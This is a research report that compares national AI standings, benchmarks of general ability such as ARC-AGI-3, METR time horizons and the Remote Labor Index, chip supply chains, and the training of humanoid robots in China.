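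K2 Horizon, a model from the Emirati university MBZUAI, scored 41 points behind the frontier, too low to support the university's claim that it "cements the UAE's leadership in building frontier-grade AI systems". MBZUAI has a better case on openness and size. It describes K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release so far and says its three smallest versions, which can run on phones or watches, are the best of their size.

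Many of these developers have goals other than building the world's most capable model. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, Cohere sells models that companies can run privately, and Mistral lets European firms use AI without handing their data to American companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* found that AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, had become a central principle of national policies in 2025. A government that cares mainly about sovereignty may accept a model that is a year behind the most capable ones.

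Japan's strongest entry is Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Sakana says it can match Anthropic's Mythos, but it does so by calling on American laboratories' models, according to Axios. This makes it hard to say whose model Fugu Ultra is, and most of that capability would presumably disappear if those laboratories cut Sakana off. Other Japanese developers, such as Preferred Networks and Rakuten, build their own models, but the Artificial Analysis leaderboard does not include them. Rakuten's are mainly for Japanese speakers, so a mostly English index would understate them anyway.

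### South Korea's third place

Artificial Analysis has said that South Korea holds "a clear third place", Kim (2026) reported in August for the Korean business site Edaily. On version 4 of the index, Motif 3 scored 47 and Solar Pro 4, from the start-up Upstage, scored 42. These were the highest scores outside the United States and China, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). Motif 3 was 16 points behind the best American model, which scored 63, and about 10 points behind Kimi K3, if K3's July score of 57 still stood.

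Motif 3's position on version 5 is unclear because the new questions lowered some scores far more than others. SemiAnalysis noted that Motif 3 was well ahead of two American open-weight models, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, on the old version. Both score 12 on the new one. Motif 3 would therefore probably score more than 12, but whether it would beat Mistral's 26 is unknown.

South Korea's case rests partly on how many of its companies have capable models. Four scored above 30 on version 4, and the two start-ups among them outscored SK Telecom and LG, whose models are more than twice as large. *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that South Korea also came third in Stanford's count of notable models for 2025, with five, compared with 50 for the United States and 30 for China.

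There is reason to be a little suspicious of the Korean scores, because the companies had a direct incentive to do well on this index. The government runs a competition to develop a national model, and benchmarks, including results from Artificial Analysis, made up 40% of the marks in the second round. Edaily reports criticism in South Korea that such scores don't adequately measure a model's practical usefulness.

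### Crediting Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its Californian laboratory Google Brain in 2023. The combined company, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models, with researchers in Britain and the United States.

Epoch AI's tables differ on which country Google DeepMind belongs to. One, covering models up to December 2025, assigns it to both the United States and the United Kingdom. Another, which runs to June 2026, lists only the United States, and a third lists the United Kingdom first. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the December table. According to the page with that table, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, which is true only if Gemini 3 Pro counts as American.

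The next table shows each country's best score under two rules. The first credits a model to the country of the company that owns the laboratory, and the second to the country where the laboratory has its headquarters.

| Index | By ownership | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, December 2025 | US 154.0, China 145.3 | UK 154.0, US 152.0, China 145.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, June 2026 | US 161.3, China 153.2 | US 161.3, UK 155.1, China 153.2 |
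| Artificial Analysis, version 5, October 2026 | US 59, China 46, France 26 | UK 59, US 58, China 46 |

Under the second rule, China comes third every time and the United Kingdom comes first twice. Some of these leads are very small. In Epoch's data, the confidence intervals of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overlap heavily, as do those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max.

Headquarters are only a rough guide to where research happens, since much of the work on Gemini takes place in California. Britain and the United States each deserve part of the credit, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate their shares. Britain's share is probably too large to describe frontier research as solely American and Chinese.

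For a claim about leading powers, ownership is the better rule. Google's management in California decides what DeepMind builds, which chips it gets and when it releases a model. The British government can regulate and tax the London office, but it could not order the next Gemini for its own use. The United Kingdom would still belong on a list of countries that have people who can build a frontier model.

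### How composite rankings choose a third country

Composite rankings combine many statistics about a country into one number. The best known, Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, compares 36 countries on 42 indicators. It groups the indicators into eight pillars, ranging from research and infrastructure to education and public opinion, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024).

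The tool first puts every indicator on the same scale. According to Aigazine, it uses min-max normalization, which turns a country's value $x$ into

$$s = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The highest country gets 100 and the lowest gets 0. The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and then of the pillars. The default weights reflect the Stanford team's judgment of what matters, and users can change them.

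This method pushes the other countries' scores close together when one country is far ahead. For example, American companies received 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025. If the tool uses the raw amounts and the lowest country received almost nothing, China scores about 4 out of 100 on that indicator. Countries with less investment than China would all score between 0 and 4, so their overall ranks depend mostly on other indicators, such as education or public opinion.

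In the ranking reported in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59, Japan 16.04 and Canada 15.56. China's score is much closer to India's than to that of the United States, so these scores suggest one leading country more than two.

A change of weights can easily reorder the countries below China. Suppose a user moves 10% of the total weight from a pillar on which two countries are equal to one on which they differ by 60 points. The difference between their total scores then changes by

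$$0.10 \times 60 = 6 \text{ points}$$

That is more than the 5.6 points between India and Japan, but much less than the 15.4 points between China and India. The top two places are therefore fairly safe, but third place depends a good deal on the choice of weights.

Third place varies by edition and by index. Stanford HAI ranked the United Kingdom third in its 2024 edition. That same year, the British publisher Tortoise Media ranked Singapore third in its Global AI Index, which combines measures of investment, innovation and implementation. India's third place does not reflect a strong frontier model, since Artificial Analysis lists the Indian model Sarvam 105B without a score on version 5.

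Adjusting for population changes the ranking, even at the top. Aigazine gives Stanford's per-person scores as 46.84 for Luxembourg, 43.72 for Singapore and 27.29 for the United States, with China outside the top three. These scores are a reasonable measure of AI activity relative to population, but they don't show which country is likely to build AGI first.

### Adoption

Some small countries use AI much more than the United States does. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives adoption rates of 61% for Singapore, 54% for the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% for the United States, which ranks 24th. The article also gives a figure of 53% for the share of the population that generative AI has reached within three years. This can hardly be a world average measured the same way, because only 23 countries are ahead of the United States.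 Surveys of AI use count different people and different kinds of use, so countries are best compared within a single survey.

These figures are relevant if "leading" means using AI. A country where most people use AI at work may gain more from it, at least for a while, than the country that built the models. But the rates don't measure which countries can build a frontier model, and a small country can have a high rate but few users. If the rates apply to whole populations, about 96 million Americans use AI, compared with fewer than 4 million people in Singapore.

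### Chips, lithography machines and memory

The best argument against a two-country picture is that neither country makes its most advanced AI systems alone. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips in the United States, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and Digital Today, reporting on Stanford's AI Index, names South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron as the leading producers.

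China's chip shortage shows how much these suppliers matter. Huawei cannot use TSMC's best factories or buy ASML's most advanced machines, and it depends on stockpiled foreign memory. If the same suppliers stopped serving American companies, the United States would also be in serious trouble, although the chips it already has would keep working.

Supplying parts is different from building frontier models. South Korea makes much of the memory in the world's AI chips, yet its best model was 16 points behind the leading American model in August. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power in one place and researchers who know how to use it, and selling memory provides neither. Suppliers are also not entirely free to use their position. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the US government influence over who can buy them.

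The reply is convincing about model building, but the suppliers still matter to AGI. If the next large improvements need many more chips, the pace of American progress will depend partly on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. A long stoppage at TSMC would delay new American models, but France and South Korea would not take the lead, because their developers rely on the same chips. Chinese developers could fall back on Huawei's chips, though there are far too few of them to replace TSMC's.

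## How close the strongest systems come to general ability

Researchers judge how close anyone is to AGI by comparing models with people. They look at the breadth of a model's abilities, the length of the tasks it can finish, the quality of its work on tasks people are paid to do, and its results on very hard and very easy problems. Most of the results are for American models.

### Scores across ten cognitive abilities

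*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which results go together in a century of mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

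| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
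| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

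GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, mostly because it was better at reasoning, mathematics and processing sound and images. Neither model could store new memories. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, both by then well behind the strongest systems. The definition is a list of tasks that anyone can give a model and grade by hand, so others could publish newer scores, though graders might disagree.

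The zero for memory storage would be the hardest score to update, because developers have found ways around the problem. A model can refer back to a very long conversation, write notes to a file or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. People also rely on notes, but most jobs require them to learn in other ways too.

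Critics object to adding up the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the related point that an average lets a strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ before taking the tenth root:

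$$\left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

Both models then score zero. If GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 4.9 out of 10, while its ordinary total would rise only from 57 to 58. Neither formula is very satisfying, because a little memory surely takes a system more than one hundredth of the way to AGI but less than half. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, because a system with 90 points and no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

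*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies another gap in the definition, which does not specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it or must act on its own initiative. A very good chatbot could pass under the first interpretation but not the second.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its tests therefore require very little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces the third version, which consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

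According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. ARC Prize often points out that people can solve 100% of the tasks, which is true of people as a group even if a typical individual would fail many of them.

Scores on the third version rose fast. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% followed in September. The table shows the latest results, from the foundation's 4 December announcement, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

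| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it wrote. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. OpenAI reported in July that these two settings had tripled its scores. They also matter more than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort.

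Many news reports said the score jumped from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first figure is a standard result and the second is an adapter result. Between standard results, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

The adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, since human players remember more than their notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency against the median number of actions taken by people who completed each level, based on tests of about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

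ARC Prize prefers to compare developers using the standard harness, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. No model has done so yet. The foundation does not regard the adapter results as AGI either. Its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of life. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require models to come up with new ideas.

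A moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is not evidence of general ability. A model with 76 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, scored 35.69%, according to Faisal. The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest had scored 24.03%. The small model was trained from scratch for the puzzles and could hardly do anything else. A high score from a model that also writes software and answers medical questions is much better evidence.

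### The length of tasks

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays people with relevant skills to do software and research tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the probability that a model completes a task that takes people time $t$ is

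$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $k$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces these values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
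|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |

For comparison, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. Between then and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

The 80% horizons rose much less than the 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had double the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that $k$ is about 0.6. With that value, the formula gives a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, equal to three days of human work, but only a 91% chance of completing a 15-minute one. The long-task result is impressive, but the model still needs supervision because it fails about one in eleven of the short tasks.

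METR last updated these numbers on 8 May 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and it was already running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) noted in February that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) had expanded the suite in January, but the latest models could do all but a few of the tasks in the new version, which is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 60. A newer model might have a horizon of weeks, but METR could not use these tasks to distinguish that from a horizon of two days.

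The horizon also covers a narrow range of work. METR chose tasks that require skills used in software engineering and research, and it can score most of them automatically. A long horizon on these tasks is weak evidence of how long a model could run a shop or look after a difficult client.

### Paid and professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of jobs. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds when evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

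About half of the increase came in the last few months. In the same announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were among the strongest models available in September and October, both scored around 21%. Models have also become faster at routine office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

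OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at most paid work. A result of 41.3% is closer to that than anything available a year earlier, but it still falls short. The best model fails on more than half of the projects, even though the index counts a tie as a success. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over because the client has already written down what is needed, while someone with a permanent job has to work out much of that alone.

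Epoch AI tested models on this second kind of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It used tasks from its own research and operations and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

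The models could average 82% without a single pass because a report can be mostly right and still miss its most important finding. Epoch found that the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key results. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in systems that are supposed to check themselves.

Epoch's test is small, and its staff wrote the standard, chose the tasks and did the grading. The organisation also hires selectively, so a model could fall short of its employees and still outperform most people who might attempt the same work. Still, the test and the Remote Labor Index together suggest that the models are much better at carrying out a well-specified project than at deciding what matters in an open-ended one.

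### Famous theorems and easy questions

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes both results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

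VP ≠ VNP concerns two formulas that look almost the same. For a square table of numbers $a_{ij}$, the determinant and the permanent are

$$\det A = \sum_{\sigma} \operatorname{sgn}(\sigma) \prod_i a_{i\sigma(i)} \qquad \operatorname{perm} A = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_i a_{i\sigma(i)}$$

The determinant and the permanent of a table both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. They differ only in that the determinant gives some products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes its determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any power of the table's size.

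In one respect, an open problem is the ideal withheld test, because no developer can have trained a model on the answer. These results therefore rule out the idea that language models only repeat what they have read. Proof checkers (programs that verify every logical step) confirmed both proofs of VP ≠ VNP. According to Faisal, the organisers of the ARC Prize think such proofs draw on the same abilities as their games: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration.

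However, mathematics also suits the way developers train and use models. A proof checker can reward every successful attempt in training, and it can discard every failed one in use. If each attempt at a problem had only a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would almost certainly produce a proof:

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

When a checker can identify the one correct answer among 500 attempts, the 499 failures don't matter. Most work has no such checker, so a system's failures count against it. Developers also rarely announce the problems on which every attempt failed.

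In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail on easy questions. They wrote short questions that need no expertise, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. They kept only questions that at least one of several leading models got wrong and at least three of four people got right. The final test has 136 groups of four closely related questions.

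Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the usual single-try accuracy and the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
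|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Part of this drop occurs because each additional answer is another chance for error. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently over all questions, its chance of getting all 16 answers right would be $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%. Its actual rate is much higher because it tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly.

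People were less accurate than the best models. On the first question of each group, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and the reviewer attributed every error to the person rather than the question. Nobody asked people the same questions repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%, and people might well have scored lower. The test is therefore weak evidence that models are less reliable than people at easy tasks in general.

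Stronger evidence is that models and people fail at different tasks. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and mathematics, while models did the reverse. Errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning hardly reduced these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose by 42 points in mathematics and similar tasks but only 3 points in vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

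A model that does well on hard tasks may still be unreliable on easy ones. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result on Epoch's work test and on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, but it ranked ninth on Humanity's First Exam. An employer who chose a model by its results on the hardest tasks could easily pick the wrong one for counting stock from photographs.

### Chinese models on the same tests

There is much less direct evidence about how close Chinese models are to general ability. The 18 models in the main comparison of Humanity's First Exam all come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

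ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at only four cents per puzzle. That is well above the 46% that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, but well below the 85.0% that The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports for GPT-5.5 in April. ARC Prize gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for V4 Flash.

A contest entry suggests that Chinese models can do more than this with the right software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. The system had no internet access and used a single graphics processor for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves and record what they learn in files.

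These scores reflect the whole system more than the Chinese model. Frieder compressed the model, designed the method for these tests and ran it on software from OpenAI. In one of the selected entries for each test, the model had received further training. The contest also uses different tasks from those ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, so the 75.56% score does not show that Qwen outperforms GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3%. It does show that the parameters of a Chinese model can support this kind of learning.

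If Chinese models are four to eight months behind and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a Chinese model should handle tasks roughly 45% to 67% as long as the best American model can. This estimate assumes that the lag is the same on long tasks as on ordinary benchmarks, which is probably too generous to Chinese models, because the gap between the two countries tends to widen on harder tests. The case that China is also near AGI therefore depends mostly on inference from the American results.

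### Two readings of the evidence

Some people conclude from these results that AI ability is already general and rising fast. Within about a year, American models improved at freelance projects, unfamiliar games and research mathematics, and no single trick could explain all three gains. Broad indexes also rose. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, went from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This conclusion best fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which its games are meant to measure. It also fits Legg's minimal AGI, which requires only what most people can do.

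Others see the same results as evidence that ability is uneven in ways that matter. In their view, a system that forgets what it learned last week, misreads pictures or overlooks the main finding in its own research lacks something that an ordinary colleague has. This reading relies on definitions that require a full range of abilities, such as those used by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Hassabis. Under these definitions, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot make up for a score of zero on memory storage.

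Part of the disagreement is about what test scores mean. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor $g$. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has mostly ignored the literature on human tests. Models' scores also tend to rise together, but a single underlying ability may not be the cause. Developers train each new model on more kinds of tasks and with more compute, which could raise all the scores separately. In that case, a model that excelled on every existing test could still fail at something nobody had trained it to do.

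The second reading describes the models of December 2026 more accurately. Their results on Epoch's test and their visual errors are hard to reconcile with any definition that requires the full range of human ability. But their abilities are quickly becoming less uneven. On the stricter measure in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released about two months later, scored 73.7%. If progress continues at that pace, the visual errors may soon disappear.

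Memory is more likely to remain a problem, and it is also the area with the least evidence. The provider adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points by letting it remember more within a single game. A job requires a person to retain and build on what they learn over months, and none of these tests runs that long.

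## What humanoid robots can do

In 2025 and 2026, Chinese humanoid robots danced on television and outran the fastest human sprinter. But in those years, humanoids at a Chinese training centre sorted crates and packed noodles at about a fifth of a person's speed.

### Dances and races

In January 2025, 16 humanoids from the Hangzhou company Unitree danced with handkerchiefs at the Spring Festival Gala, Chinese state television's New Year show. Unitree's robots performed a kung fu routine at the gala a year later.

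Beijing held its first half marathon for humanoids in April 2025. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and 40 minutes, while its handlers ran beside it and changed its batteries. At the second race, in April 2026, Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, recorded a net time of 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). That is less than a third of Tiangong Ultra's time and faster than the human world record.

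The most quoted result is from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. On 22 August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran a 100-metre qualifying race in 9.39 seconds, according to Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The robot lost its balance just after the finish and crashed into a barrier, as Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) also reports. Four days later it won the final in 8.64 seconds.

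Stopping seems to be a common problem for humanoid robots. On 17 August a Unitree robot called Superman reached 12.66 metres per second, faster than Usain Bolt, and then hit a wall, according to The Economist's *China is spending big*.

Tiangong Ultra had needed 21.5 seconds for the same distance a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *What 9.39 seconds says about human ingenuity* (2026). (Global Times gives the earlier best as "over 12 seconds", but may have confused it with the improvement, 12.9 seconds.) Xinhua attributes the gain to better joints, a refined structure and new control software for high-speed running, so part of it came from mechanical engineering rather than AI.

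### How a robot learns to run

Developers usually teach a robot to run or dance through trial and error in a simulator. The result is a movement policy, a fairly small neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for the joints. The process has five steps:

1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, with the right masses, joints and motors.
2. Many times a second, the policy receives the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body and a command, such as a target speed. It answers with a target position for each joint.
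3. The simulator computes what happens next, and a scoring rule rewards the policy for matching the target speed and penalises it for falling or wasting energy.
4. A training program runs thousands of simulated robots at once and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded movements more likely.
5. Engineers copy the finished policy to the real robot, see where it fails, and correct the simulator or the rewards.

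No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers vary the physics from one simulated robot to the next. One might have a slippery floor, another a weak motor or a heavier torso. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\xi$ is the set of physical conditions. Because the policy has to do well on average over many values of $\xi$, it cannot depend on one exact level of friction. The real robot then behaves like one more variation. For a dance, engineers reward the policy for matching the recorded poses of a human dancer instead of a target speed.

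In an hour, 4,000 simulated robots practising at normal speed accumulate more than five months of experience, and their falls break nothing. Running suits simulated training because a hard, flat track is easy to simulate, success is easy to score, and the robot has to recognise little besides its lane. A policy trained only to reproduce a dance cannot detect a chair left on the stage.

### How a robot learns to handle objects

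Clearing a table is harder to learn in simulation than running is. The robot has to find each object with its cameras, work out which one the instruction refers to, choose a grip and react if the object slips. Fabric, cables and food are difficult to simulate accurately, and objects vary far more than running tracks do.

Developers therefore use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model as

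$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ is the camera images, $\ell_t$ is the instruction and $q_t$ is the position of the robot's joints. The output $A_t$ is the next $H$ actions. Predicting them together reduces the build-up of small errors and lets a model that computes only a few times a second control a robot that needs dozens of commands a second.

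Training starts from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can recognize a mug but can't yet direct a robot to pick one up. To teach it that, developers need recordings of robots doing the task, which usually come from teleoperation. A person wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and uses two handheld controllers to move the robot. The robot copies the person's movements, and a computer records the images and actions together.

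Training humanoids is slow work. In April 2026, Reuters reporters visited a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where a dozen trainers were guiding some of its more than 100 humanoids through simple tasks. An experienced trainer got about one usable movement in 50 attempts and a novice about one in 300, according to SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, which carries the Reuters investigation. Hou (2026) reports in *Domestic reboot* that a larger centre in Beijing has nearly 200 human teachers for 100 robots.

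The American company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and several later models used 20,000 hours or more. The analyst Poe Zhao, citing industry estimates, told Reuters that the sector has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs 100 million. The 100 million figure is a guess, because nobody has built a robot with "true physical intelligence" and counted the hours it took. If it is right, 100,000 humanoids each recording eight usable hours a day would fill the gap in about four months. If only one fiftieth of that time was usable, they would need about 17 years, and 100,000 people to operate them.

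Companies also count data differently. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI expected to have more than a million hours of real-world interaction data by 2026, twice Zhao's figure for the entire sector. Presumably much of it does not meet Zhao's quality standard.

Developers are looking for cheaper sources of training data. NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of first-person video to train one version of its GR00T model, and Alibaba's Qwen-VLA learned partly from 7.2 million simulated movements. Robots can also learn from their own attempts at a job. Kadam and Parsa describe one such method, RECAP, which more than doubled the amount of work done on its hardest test tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

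Small changes can disrupt the resulting models. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after minor changes to a scene. Researchers and executives told Reuters that a factory robot that has mastered one workstation may fail if the lighting, the angle or the object changes.

### Success rates on manipulation tests

Most published success rates based on many trials come from simulation. NVIDIA runs RoboLab, a simulated test of 120 tasks that mostly involve picking up and placing objects. The table shows selected models from each country.

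| Model | Developer | Successes | Rate | Rate on complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | SenseTime, China | 685 of 1,200 | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | HiDream, China | 479 of 1,200 | 39.9% | 32.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | NVIDIA, United States | 441 of 1,200 | 36.8% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, United States | 336 of 1,200 | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | NVIDIA, United States | 87 of 1,200 | 7.2% | 0% |

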